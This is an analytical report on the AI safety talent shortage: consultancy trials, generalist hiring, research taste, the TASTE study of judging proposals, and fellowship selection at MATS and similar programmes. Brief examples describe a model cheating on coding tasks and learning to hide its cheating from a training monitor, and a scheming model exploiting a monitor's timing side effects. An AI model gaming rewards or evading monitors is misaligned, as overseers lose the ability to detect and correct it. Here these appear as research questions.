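The profile data brought every estimated share well below the assumed one. But for the 20 giant firms, which account for more than a third of the total, doubling the assumed share would still roughly double the estimate. The language models read only about 250,000 profiles. For firms whose profiles they couldn't read, the researchers generated artificial records to match the keyword counts, then halved the results because this method had overestimated elsewhere.

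Schons and colleagues checked the method on well-known AI companies. It estimated that nine people at Anthropic had the skills for machine-learning research, which is absurd for a company with 2,000 employees. They attribute this to assumptions meant for consultancies and to the fact that language models hadn't read the employees' profiles. The second explanation can't account for the result at Google DeepMind, where the models did read the profiles. The six methods individually identified between 801 and 1,900 people there, but the final estimate was 237. The estimate for OpenAI was 96.

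These failures show how far off the method can be when its assumptions don't fit. They don't prove the consultancy total wrong, because the assumptions may suit consultancies quite well. A careful count at two or three of the giant firms would probably be more useful than scoring another 100,000 profiles. The search also relied on LinkedIn and was only in English, so it may have missed many people outside Europe and North America.

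### What happened when consultancies did the work

The practical trial is better evidence that capable teams exist, but it provides little evidence of how many there are. Schons and colleagues approached 97 firms, made contact with 47 and received 20 applications. Twelve applicants dropped out or failed the selection. The other eight each did a three-day trial in July and August 2025, using the equivalent of two full-time people.

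Their task was unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. The researchers gave the firms an existing unlearning method and asked them to apply it in stages, removing one portion of the data after another. The teams also had to build this into an unfamiliar research codebase, report daily and write up the results. Two machine-learning researchers marked each submission, weighting technical correctness at 40% and whether the experiments were rigorous and repeatable at 25%.

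Three of the eight firms scored above 90% and earned a full recommendation for AI safety work. Two scored between 50% and 70% and earned a conditional one, and three failed. Five successes out of eight is encouraging, but with so few firms, the true success rate for similar applicants could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The researchers approached 97 firms, and only about one in 20 earned any recommendation. The trial also can't confirm the estimate of 1,121, because 57 of those 97 firms weren't among the 403 in the headcount study.

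Two of the firms did the trial for free, and the rest charged between $45 and $350 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, $350 an hour comes to $700,000, well above METR's top salary. However, a client can stop paying a contractor when the project ends.

AI agents did worse than the recommended firms. Runs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored between 30% and 40%, mostly because they wrote plausible code without completing the experiments. That comparison is more than a year old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the skills AI models need for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

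Working with the firms showed that even very competent consultancies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the project's goals and direct it. This is the most important finding for the rival view, because it means the field could hire hundreds of capable engineers this way and still need the people it is shortest of. Small firms also had little spare capacity, and large ones required contracts above a minimum size.

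Contractors might nonetheless need less of a senior researcher's time than newcomers do, because they already know how to organise a project and debug code, and they have managers of their own. If directing a team of four took the same two hours a week as mentoring one fellow, each supervisor could oversee much more work. Schons and colleagues didn't measure how much supervision contractors need. It would be sensible to record this in the first few contracts, since the value of those 1,121 people depends on it.

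### The argument for generalists

Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programmes, and Constellation, which provides office space for people in the field, agree that the field needs more people but think it is looking for the wrong ones. In spring 2026 they argued that the field is limited most by a shortage of generalists, meaning operations staff, programme managers, grantmakers, recruiters, and people who can start or run organisations.

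They based this partly on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. By their account, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies may get hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. Kairos and Constellation counted more than 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They counted about seven fellowships for all other roles, with roughly 300 places. People who want to be researchers can usually see what to do next, but those who want to build organisations often run a university group for a while and then hope an employer will take a chance on them.

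Kairos and Constellation claim that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they are more valuable. They expect more money to reach the field over the next two or three years and worry that it will go unspent if nobody can set up and run the projects. They also think additional researchers outside the top 10% now add less than they used to. Their account can be consistent with Barnes's if METR's hiring bar is far above what most employers call qualified.

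Their figures come from their own networks, and they had a new generalist residency to promote. The shortage also depends on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation list three requirements: strong commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety and general competence. If 30% of 300 applicants are committed, 30% are competent and 10% know the field, and these traits are unrelated, about three applicants will have all three. An employer willing to teach AI safety would have 27 to choose from.

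They reply that employers can hire accountants, lawyers and personnel staff from anywhere, but that a programme manager has to understand the field well enough to recognise an opportunity that an outsider would miss. That seems right for a manager who decides which projects to start, but it is less convincing for one who mainly keeps existing projects on schedule.

The shortage also varies a lot between employers. A team inside a large AI company can use the company's recruiters and finance department, and a small non-profit may need only one operations person and find them through a friend. The shortage is probably worst at organisations that are growing fast enough to need several operations people but aren't yet well known. For misalignment research, filling these jobs would mainly help by giving senior researchers more time for supervision, so the argument about generalists depends partly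 on the argument about supervision.

### Overlooked outsiders

The field often hires from its own small circle, which seems odd if it is short of experienced people. Experienced managers from government, charities or industry can struggle to get in because the people hiring have often spent most of their careers in AI safety and don't know how to read outsiders' CVs. Newcomers may also care a great deal about the problem but not know the vocabulary insiders use to show that they care.

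People in the field disagree about how quickly outsiders can catch up. Some employers say a good senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks, whereas good judgement about running organisations takes years to develop. Sceptics think that anyone who says "weeks" either has low standards or is counting on a lot of individual mentoring that nobody will provide. The disagreement is sharpest over research managers. Some think managers can't help with a project they don't understand, while others think seniority matters more and managers can learn the context quickly.

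Both sides could be right about different jobs. A former head of operations at a charity can handle contracts and hiring without knowing what a linear probe is, but she couldn't yet judge which of two stalled experiments is worth another month of work.

Technical teams may also overlook researchers who study people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research that collects data directly from people, for example through experiments, surveys or interviews. Participants broadly agreed that such research is valuable and that the field does too little of it. Technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated less often with other disciplines.

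Bo and colleagues point to an earlier mistake in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems give reasons for their outputs. Researchers built many tools on the assumption that explanations would help people make better decisions. When others finally tested the tools on people, they found that explanations could lead users to trust the system too much and make worse decisions.

Misalignment researchers could make a similar mistake. Suppose the monitor in the invented coding project writes a short explanation whenever it flags cheating, and a human reviewer decides what to do. The explanations might help reviewers catch more cheating, but they might also make reviewers careless about everything the monitor didn't flag. An experimental psychologist would give the explanations to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and compare the two groups.

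Such an experiment is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of reviewers who spot a hidden cheat, she would need about 150 reviewers in each group. Hiring programmers for an hour each at $100 would cost $30,000. A technical colleague could instead have a language model play all 300 reviewers in an afternoon for very little money. The simulation wouldn't show how real reviewers behave, but a busy team would understandably choose it.

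The survey supports this explanation. Participants felt most held back by shortages of time, money and people to study, so hiring a psychologist without giving her a budget would achieve little. The sample also leans towards universities, where 71% of the participants worked, and the interviewees were volunteers who were probably more interested in this kind of research than most.

Bo and colleagues want more research, much of it on emotional dependence on chatbots, manipulation and other harms to users, which misalignment teams mostly leave to others. The case for hiring psychologists is strongest in teams that study human oversight, because those teams' methods eventually depend on how a tired reviewer responds to a warning.

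## Whether research taste can be recognised and taught

The consultancies in the trial by Schons and colleagues could write the code, but they wanted an experienced alignment researcher to decide what the project was for. People in the field call this judgement research taste. If taste is what makes senior researchers so hard to replace, the field can get more of it by teaching newcomers or by finding newcomers who already have some, and both require people who can recognise it.

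### Four decisions in one project

The short entry *Research Taste* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers "towards productive lines of inquiry". Nanda's *My Research Process* (2025) applies the term more broadly, to every open-ended research decision with no obvious way to find the right answer. *TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure taste in language models, follows Nanda and Chris Olah of Anthropic in using this broader sense. It separates strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to go about it.

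The invented coding project involves at least four such decisions, and the first is which problem to study. Suppose the lead can ask whether penalising the model for flagged cheating teaches it to hide its cheating, or which of six wordings makes the monitor flag the most cheating. The wording question can certainly be answered within a week, but the answer may not hold for the next model. The hiding question could take months and lead nowhere, but a clear result would matter to every company that trains a model against a monitor. A lead with good taste can judge fairly well whether the hiding question is worth risking those months, and will sometimes choose the wording question instead.

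The team then has to choose the next experiment. Suppose the monitor's flags have fallen but the hidden check still finds plenty of cheating. The team could repeat the experiment on a larger model, which would look impressive in a paper, or show the same transcripts to a second monitor that wasn't used in training. If the second monitor catches the cheating, the model has probably learned the first monitor's blind spot. If it misses the cheating too, the model has become harder to catch in general. These explanations call for different remedies, and testing a larger model would not help the team choose between them. Experimentalists such as Ethan Perez are valued largely for making this kind of choice quickly.

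Judging a result also takes taste. If the flags drop almost to zero in the first few minutes of training, an experienced researcher would check whether the monitor was still receiving transcripts before telling anyone. The penalty may have worked very well, but a few minutes is suspiciously soon for the model to have learned anything. Nanda says that when he has a beautiful hypothesis he wants to believe, he often feels uneasy, as if something about it is unstable. He tries to work out why, then designs an experiment to test that weak point.

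The last decision is when to stop. After three weeks, three of the four models have learned to hide their cheating and one hasn't. Investigating the exception may take another month and reveal only a quirk of that model, or it may show how to prevent hiding altogether. The team can't calculate which is more likely from the data it has.

Employers explicitly ask for taste. In 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* on its Preparedness team, which deals with severe risks from the company's models. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Because the job involves risks that may not exist yet, OpenAI considers it "especially important that people in this role are tasteful and strategic".

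An OpenAI job listing asks for "strong strategic and research taste", which it explains as the ability to prioritise well where feedback is weak. The recruit might have to turn an aim as vague as preparing for future misalignment into a project such as testing whether monitors can catch a scheming model (one that secretly works against its overseers). In May, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported a suggestion that the phrase was partly about tact, since someone who warns of hypothetical dangers inside a very valuable company must avoid both causing panic and getting sidelined. The listing supports a simpler reading, because it explains taste in terms of prioritising and asks for clear communication separately.

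In May, IBTimes UK reported an OpenAI salary of $295,000 to $445,000, and by October the company was offering $380,000 to $500,000. It is paying a lot for good judgement, though people working on these problems have very little chance to find out whether theirs is good.

### How people are said to learn it

Nanda thinks that talent helps but people mostly learn research taste, and that they can learn it faster by being deliberate about it. He compares the process to training a neural network on very little data. How much data a researcher gets depends on how soon they find out whether each decision was right. Someone who designs two quick experiments a day will see about 450 of them work or fail in a year, while someone who picks a new project every six months will learn how only two choices a year turned out.

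*My Research Process* therefore advises beginners to concentrate on skills with quick feedback, such as coding, running experiments and explaining simple results. It says they can rely on a mentor or an established research direction for the choice of project, and shouldn't worry if their own judgement about projects takes much longer to develop. Small projects also help because they give quicker feedback. Someone who follows Nanda's advice to begin with throwaway projects of one to five days might finish ten in a couple of months, and so get ten chances to choose a question and see how it turned out.

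Nanda thinks a mentor is perhaps the biggest help, because a mentor can tell a learner in a minute what they would otherwise learn from months on a failed project. He suggests that before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, the learner should predict the answer and the reasons for it. If the mentor answers differently, the learner should find out why, then paraphrase the mentor's reasoning and ask what they have missed. Nanda calls this one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.

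Suppose the scientist in the coding project expects the mentor to choose the larger model, because reviewers like scale, but the mentor chooses the second monitor. When the scientist asks why, the mentor explains that they started by asking which result would rule out an explanation. Unlike the choice itself, that question is something the scientist can use again for the next decision.

Learners can also get more out of their own experiments by writing down what they expect to happen. If a fellow gives each of 40 experiments an 80% chance of working, about 32 should work. If only 24 do, the fellow is overconfident, and the log may show which kinds of experiment they overestimate. Nanda recommends doing the same with papers, by predicting the methods and results before reading on. But published papers are a biased sample, because failures rarely appear in print. Even great papers have flaws,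 and new researchers tend to assume everything in them was done for a good reason.

Research taste is partly knowledge rather than gut feeling. An interpretability researcher needs to know how language models process text, which techniques exist and what each can show, and people can learn most of that from reading and conversation. They also need some idea of which open problems matter. Confidence helps people keep going through months when nothing works, but in Nanda's experience they generally become sure of their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct. Some of the people he mentors start out far too attached to flawed ideas, and watching a few of those ideas fail tends to help a lot.

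All this is sensible advice from someone who has mentored many people, though he doesn't compare people who followed it with people who didn't. His warning that taste from other disciplines often transfers poorly also weakens the case for recruiting experienced outsiders as supervisors.

Predicting a mentor's answers teaches the learner what the mentor thinks, which is useful only if the mentor is usually right. A mentor can judge five project ideas in an hour, but trying them out would take years, so nobody will know at the time if two of the judgments are just that mentor's quirks. One way to look for quirks is to check whether experienced researchers agree with one another.

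### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published in late August, did this. It mainly tested whether AI models can judge safety research, but it first needed human judgements for comparison.

The researchers started from 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for research fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of filtering left 45 questions with three proposals each. One question was how to anticipate a scheming model's attacks when no existing test covers them. One proposal was to measure whether a model attacks more successfully if it can observe side effects of the system that monitors it, such as delays.

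The judges were ten researchers from MATS and Constellation with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the two in the other pair. Researchers in the same pair might have agreed only because one persuaded the other during their discussion. For every five questions, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion, or about six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal.

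Two people choosing at random between two proposals would agree half the time. For proposals that answered the same question, the researchers did this well:

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion (comparisons) | Agreement after discussion (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

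Only the confident judgements made after discussion are clearly better than chance. The headline improvement from 53% to 68% compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Overall agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons, a nine-point difference could easily be luck. Discussion may mainly have helped people find out which of their opinions deserved confidence.

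Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals in the final benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about it after discussion and the proposals' overall scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs. In 74 of them, the two proposals answered different questions.

Often nobody in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues randomly drew one of that pair's scores for each proposal and checked which was higher. The result agreed with the original judgement 77% of the time across 85 pairs of proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both.

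The researchers think the 77% figure is slightly too low, because people use a five-point scale differently. It may also be slightly too high, because they justified their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data, and thresholds that fit one set of judgements usually do a little worse on the next.

Low agreement can make researchers look less competent than they are. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each have a chance q of picking it, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

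A = q² + (1 − q)².

Researchers who agree with each other only 53% of the time could each be right 62% of the time, and 77% agreement would correspond to each being right about 87% of the time. These figures assume that there is a right answer and that the researchers' mistakes are unrelated. If all ten researchers favour a technique because it is fashionable, they will agree more often without being right more often.

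### Personal preference or a hard test

These results may mean that taste is partly personal, and that two good researchers can understand a proposal equally well but disagree about whether to spend four months on it. They may also mean that the test was too hard, because the proposals were very similar and the judges had too little experience or time.

The recorded discussions help a little. Baig and colleagues had AI models sort the causes of disagreement:

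| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
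| Other | 19% |

Only the second row, about a fifth of the disagreements, is a matter of taste in the everyday sense. Someone who cares most about novelty and someone who cares most about getting a result can disagree without either being wrong. An experiment might settle the disagreements in the first row, which are about whether the technique generalises, though perhaps too late for someone who has to choose a project this month. The disagreements in the four rows after these, 37% in total, look fixable with clearer writing, clearer instructions, more reading and more time.

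The proposals were also probably hard to tell apart, because the same AI model wrote them all and the filtering had already removed most of the weak ones. Researchers agreed more when they saw a big difference between two proposals. Among confident judgements after discussion, requiring a gap of at least two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question, and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. The 83% is based on fewer than 20 comparisons, but the 79% is based on almost 150. This suggests that taste is not purely personal, because if it were, one person's strong preference would not help predict a stranger's.

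A researcher who has spent four years in the field and started a new project every six months has seen how about eight choices of project turned out, which is not many by Nanda's account of how people learn strategic taste. Some of the ten also judged proposals outside their own specialities, and Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match judges to narrower areas.

But more senior judges might not agree any better. A commenter on *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* observed that many AI safety researchers consider most of some other researchers' work nearly useless, or even harmful. Wentworth, for example, thinks most of the field works on what is easy to study rather than on what matters. Veterans like him have had years to read the proposals carefully and still disagree about which problems are important. The commenter suggested judging juniors, as far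 as possible, on core skills that are useful in many research directions, so that their prospects don't depend on whether the assessor likes their topic.

The second reading probably explains more of the near-chance figure. Strangers mostly agreed about clear cases, which is fair evidence that researchers share some taste, but the study gives no evidence that they agree about close cases, which are common. Of the 353 same-question comparisons after discussion, only about one in 20 involved both strong confidence and a wide gap. A research lead choosing among three decent ideas for next month will rarely have a choice that clear, and a different lead might well choose differently.

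Agreement also doesn't show that a proposal is good. Baig and colleagues measured whether researchers preferred the same proposals, but a popular proposal can still fail. They mention that others have measured taste by later citations, conference acceptance or experimental results. Papers on fashionable topics get more citations, and acceptance depends on another panel of judges. Experimental results are the fairest standard, but using them requires running the experiments, even for proposals that nobody liked.

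This suggests that someone learning from a mentor would do better to predict the answers of two mentors instead of one. If both prefer the second monitor for the same reason, that reason is probably worth remembering. If they disagree because one of them likes bigger models, the learner can treat that as a personal preference.

### Judging people who have barely started

Recognising taste in an applicant is harder than recognising a good proposal, because the employer has to predict the applicant's later decisions. In early 2023 the researcher LawrenceC, then at ARC, argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that newcomers take rejection too seriously. Applications and interviews don't always show an applicant's current skill, and first impressions at conferences show even less. Even performance in a research job is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who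 do badly in one role may do well in another that seems similar. One commenter on the post felt fairly mediocre in three AI safety internships, each in a different area, and then found that interpretability suited them.

LawrenceC's own record is an example. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* recounts that OpenAI rejected him for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview. Reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, harshly criticised the first draft of his first paper. By 2023 he had received offers from several AI labs and had more than five recent papers he was proud of. OpenAI may still have judged him correctly at the time, since he could have improved later. If people learn taste over years, even a good test at the beginning can't measure it very well.

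Experts also disagree about finished work, which is much easier to assess than promise. Three reviewers initially scored a Redwood Research paper 3, 5 and 9. A preprint server twice rejected Nanda's work on grokking, in which a model suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training examples. ICLR later selected an updated version for a spotlight.

LawrenceC collected one senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior researchers, comparing how promising each had seemed at first with how promising they seemed later. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by an average of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall, but they were often off by a point or more. Of the two juniors who turned out strongest, one had first seemed "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

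If rating changes of this size are independent and follow a bell curve, the gap between two fellowship applicants' ratings changes with a standard deviation of 1.37 × √2, or about 1.94. An applicant who starts 0.4 points ahead of another then has about a 58% chance of still being ahead later, and one who starts three points ahead has about a 94% chance. First ratings of this quality can separate promising applicants from hopeless ones, but they are almost no help in deciding who deserves the last place in a cohort. This researcher's first ratings also missed the two best people. The true errors may be larger, because the same person supplied both ratings and may have stuck to some early opinions.

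*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes the general point that even the best ways of assessing candidates are "just moderately correlated with job performance". A moderately correlated test can still be useful to an employer who has to narrow down 1,000 applicants, because it is far better than choosing at random.

### Coding tests and taste tests

A timed coding test is the usual way to shorten such a list. It is cheap, every applicant takes the same one, and it measures engineering skill, which misalignment teams need. It has known weaknesses even as a test of engineering. Senior engineers tend to think about a problem before they start typing, which slows them down, and applicants can practise the kinds of question that come up. The test also involves none of the four decisions in the coding project. Someone else has already chosen the problem, a computer marks the answer, and the test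 ends when time runs out.

A programme could test taste more directly by giving applicants pairs of research proposals and asking which is better, but the answer key is hard to find. If one mentor supplies it, the test measures agreement with that mentor. An organiser could use only pairs on which experienced researchers mostly agree, as in the 92 pairs from the study, but then the test covers only the easier choices.

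The test would also have to be long. Suppose one applicant agrees with the answer key 77% of the time, like the researchers in the study, and another agrees 60% of the time, like the best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested. On ten pairs, the better applicant would score higher only about four times in five, counting a tie as half. On all 92 pairs, they would do so about 99 times in 100. But those pairs contain 50 proposals, which take five hours to read at six minutes each, and few programmes could ask that of every applicant. A programme could give the full test only to the last 50 or so applicants, when the choices are closest.

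Asking applicants to explain their choices would add useful information. An applicant might prefer the less popular proposal because they know somebody has already tried the other, and their explanation would show better judgement than a lucky guess. But an experienced researcher would have to mark the explanations, and their own taste would affect the marks.

### What counts as a good test

To find out whether a test works, a programme has to compare the scores with something that happens later. The easiest comparison is with mentors' choices. Fellowships such as MATS let mentors decide whom to take, so the organisers can check whether mentors rank high scorers highly.

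A mentor's ranking of applicants is a forecast, and it covers more than research ability. A mentor with a half-built monitor may rank an applicant highly because the applicant knows the right software or already agrees with the mentor about what is worth doing. Many technical mentors seem to look mainly for people who can carry out research, and expect them to pick up taste on the job. A good test of research taste could therefore predict rankings poorly and still predict who will be doing good research in three years. Conversely, if mentors see the test scores before ranking applicants, the scores will predict the rankings even if the test is worthless.

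Mentors' ratings at the end of a fellowship are better evidence, because by then the mentors have watched the fellows work. But only people who were admitted receive these ratings, and this can make a good test look useless.

Suppose that among all applicants, test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later research performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That would be a very good test. The programme admits the top tenth by score. Everyone it admits now has a high score, so small differences in score are all that is left to compare, and other qualities account for most of the differences in performance. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among the admitted divided by the spread among everyone, the correlation among the admitted is

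r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For the top tenth of a bell curve, u is about 0.41, and the correlation falls from 0.5 to about 0.23. In a cohort of 60 fellows, sampling error could easily put the observed correlation anywhere between roughly zero and 0.46. The organisers might find no clear relation between test scores and the mentors' ratings, and drop a test that was working.

Selecting on two qualities can distort the evidence further. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of ten for both coding and taste, and admits anyone with a total of at least 14. A fellow who scored 4 for coding must have scored 10 for taste, while one who scored 10 for coding may have scored only 4 for taste. The best coders among the fellows will therefore tend to have the weakest taste. If mentors value both qualities equally, coding scores may barely predict their final ratings of fellows, even though they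 would have predicted success very well among all applicants. An organiser who looked only at the fellows could easily conclude that coding doesn't matter.

If a coding test predicts who gets into a programme but not who does well there, it may be a poor test, or a good one that has already screened out the people who would have done badly. To tell which, somebody has to find out what happened to people with low scores. A programme could admit a few of them without telling the mentors which ones, but mentors are volunteers with strong views about whom they will take. It could instead follow up rejected applicants and have experts judge their later research without knowing their scores. This takes fewer resources and doesn't use up places on the programme, though rejected applicants will have had less help since then than those who were admitted.

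Nanda's selection process reduces the problem somewhat. He trained 30 people for a month before taking ten of them, so he could see how all 30 chose experiments and reacted to surprising results. A month also gives people time to show whether they learn from feedback, which should matter more than their starting point if Nanda is right that taste is mostly learned. But he was still the only judge, so the process probably favoured people whose taste was close to his.

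## What fellowships changed and what their graduates do

Fellowships grew quickly in 2026. They let mentors watch newcomers work for months before anyone has to decide whether to hire them. Some organisations that run fellowships also started programmes for managers, founders and senior researchers.

### From application to job at MATS

MATS calls itself the largest AI safety research fellowship. Its summer 2026 cohort was its biggest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. That autumn it went from two cohorts a year to three. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 fellows a year, in a field that had about 620 technical staff in 2025 by one estimate.

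Applicants for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 chose from seven tracks, wrote two long answers, took a 20-minute reasoning test and named two referees. On the empirical track, those who advanced then took one or two tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment that takes three to five hours. Those who passed applied to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors read the applications, often interview applicants or set them a work test, and rank those they would take. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to match applicants with streams.

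MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026, when the process was slightly different:

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| At least one stream invited them to a test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 36% |
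| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

For the empirical track, MATS chose which applicants to send to mentors using a score that weighted research skills at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%. A language model graded the applicants' materials against written criteria. The steepest cut came afterwards, when mentors ranked fewer than a quarter of the people MATS sent them.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate counts everyone who entered the first stage; among people who completed every stage, it was about 7%. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers, equal to 5.7% of applicants, but the stages had changed by then, so the higher rate doesn't show that MATS became easier to get into. Competition grew, with completed applications rising from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026 (MATS, *C7 — How has the applicant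 pool changed across cohorts?*).

Mentors don't seem to have rated fellows more highly as acceptance rates fell. MATS (2026) found average mentor ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors may have raised their standards as the fellows improved, which would hide any progress.

Fellows' first weeks depend on their stream. In the "megastream", a large group of mentors who share one application, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and in the second week each project gets a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions. Across the programme, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. They traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end.

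Fellows who have shown promise can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted about 80% of applicants. By the end of an extension, a fellow may have a paper and a mentor who can tell an employer how they work. Fellows from the megastream often go on to jobs at their mentors' organisations.

### Five programmes compared

The main alternatives to MATS differ from it mostly in who funds them and what the funder wants in return. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists dozens of them, including LASR Labs in London. Kairos runs SPAR, which it calls the largest research training programme in the field, and Constellation runs Astra from its offices in Berkeley.

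| Programme | Length | Pay | Supervision | Places | Whom it selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks full-time, plus 6–12 months for some | $6,400 a month, housing and meals | A mentor from a company, non-profit or institute | 120 in summer 2026 | Researchers of many kinds and, since autumn 2026, founders and managers |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months full-time | $3,850 a week | Anthropic researchers, who pitch the projects | Over 200 since early 2025 | People who can carry out empirical research, with or without credentials |
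| Astra | Five months full-time | $8,400 a month | Experienced researchers in Berkeley | – | People moving into full-time safety work or founding organisations |
| SPAR | Part-time, remote | None | A mentor, at a distance | About 300 in one 2025 round | People who can't yet, or don't want to, work on safety full-time |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks full-time | £15,000 in total | Small teams share one project | – | People ready to take a project from idea to publication |

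Anthropic pays its fellows about $16,700 a month, based on the weekly stipend reported in Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. That is more than two and a half times what MATS pays, although MATS also covers housing. Anthropic can justify the expense partly as recruitment, because it has four months to assess each fellow as a possible employee. It also gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, roughly the same as Astra.

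According to Larkin, one estimate from May put Anthropic's acceptance rate near 1.6%, from more than 2,000 applications. The selective full-time programmes accepted about 3–10%, and part-time remote ones closer to 20%. SPAR doesn't have to house or pay anyone, so it can take chances on people other programmes reject, some of whom later apply to those programmes with a finished project.

None of the programmes formally requires a doctorate. Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, and it doesn't require published papers or experience in machine learning. In practice it is looking for experimentalists, since its fellows work on empirical questions proposed by its own researchers. OpenAI has since copied the format. Its fellows get a stipend, computing time and a mentor, can work alongside other fellows at Constellation, and are expected to produce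 a paper, benchmark or dataset. Its topics go beyond misalignment and include ethics and privacy.

### Responses to a shortage of senior people

Most of what the programmes have added recently is meant to get around the shortage of experienced supervisors or a related shortage of managers.

The simplest response is to recruit more mentors. With 100 mentors for 120 fellows, no one has to take many. Co-mentoring in the megastream also lets a researcher with an hour or two to spare help on someone else's project. But the mentors mostly work at Anthropic, Redwood, Britain's AI Security Institute and similar places, which need the same people to supervise their own junior staff, and a fellowship can't produce more experienced researchers in the year it needs them. It also relies heavily on a few enthusiastic mentors, including Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

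Research managers are meant to save mentors time. At MATS they now meet most fellows and mentors every week, but figures from Rocket and colleagues suggest that they help fellows much more than they save mentors time.

Extensions exist because 12 weeks is very little time to learn research. A fellow might spend two of those weeks choosing a project and another two writing it up. With another six to 12 months, they could finish one project, start a second, and make more of the decisions themselves.

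MATS now gives empirical applicants tests of research taste, which are meant to find people who will need less guidance. Applications alone do little to identify such people. Everything MATS knew about applicants explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and scores on its timed coding test were almost unrelated to those ratings.

MATS's track for founders and managers, new in autumn 2026, responds to the shortage of people who can run things. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* argues that the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them, and more money than anyone is ready to spend well. Fellows spend the programme building something new, with weekly advice from people who have founded or run organisations. Some mentors set a high bar, and one asks for experience such as helping a start-up grow as an early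 hire, five years of fast promotion at a top consultancy, or having led a research fellowship. That stream would do more to teach experienced operators about AI safety than to teach beginners to manage.

Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency to train more generalists, whom they had found to be scarce. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* announced the programme. The first 27 residents spent three months in Berkeley. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) lists projects such as a shared directory of talent and work as chief of staff at new organisations. Two residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, set up a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field. Larkin credits the residency with two more programmes, one of them a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

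Two of these three talent programmes look for experienced people, whom the field is short of. A workshop that brings in five good managers would have been worth its cost, even though a sceptic might object that one talent programme is producing others.

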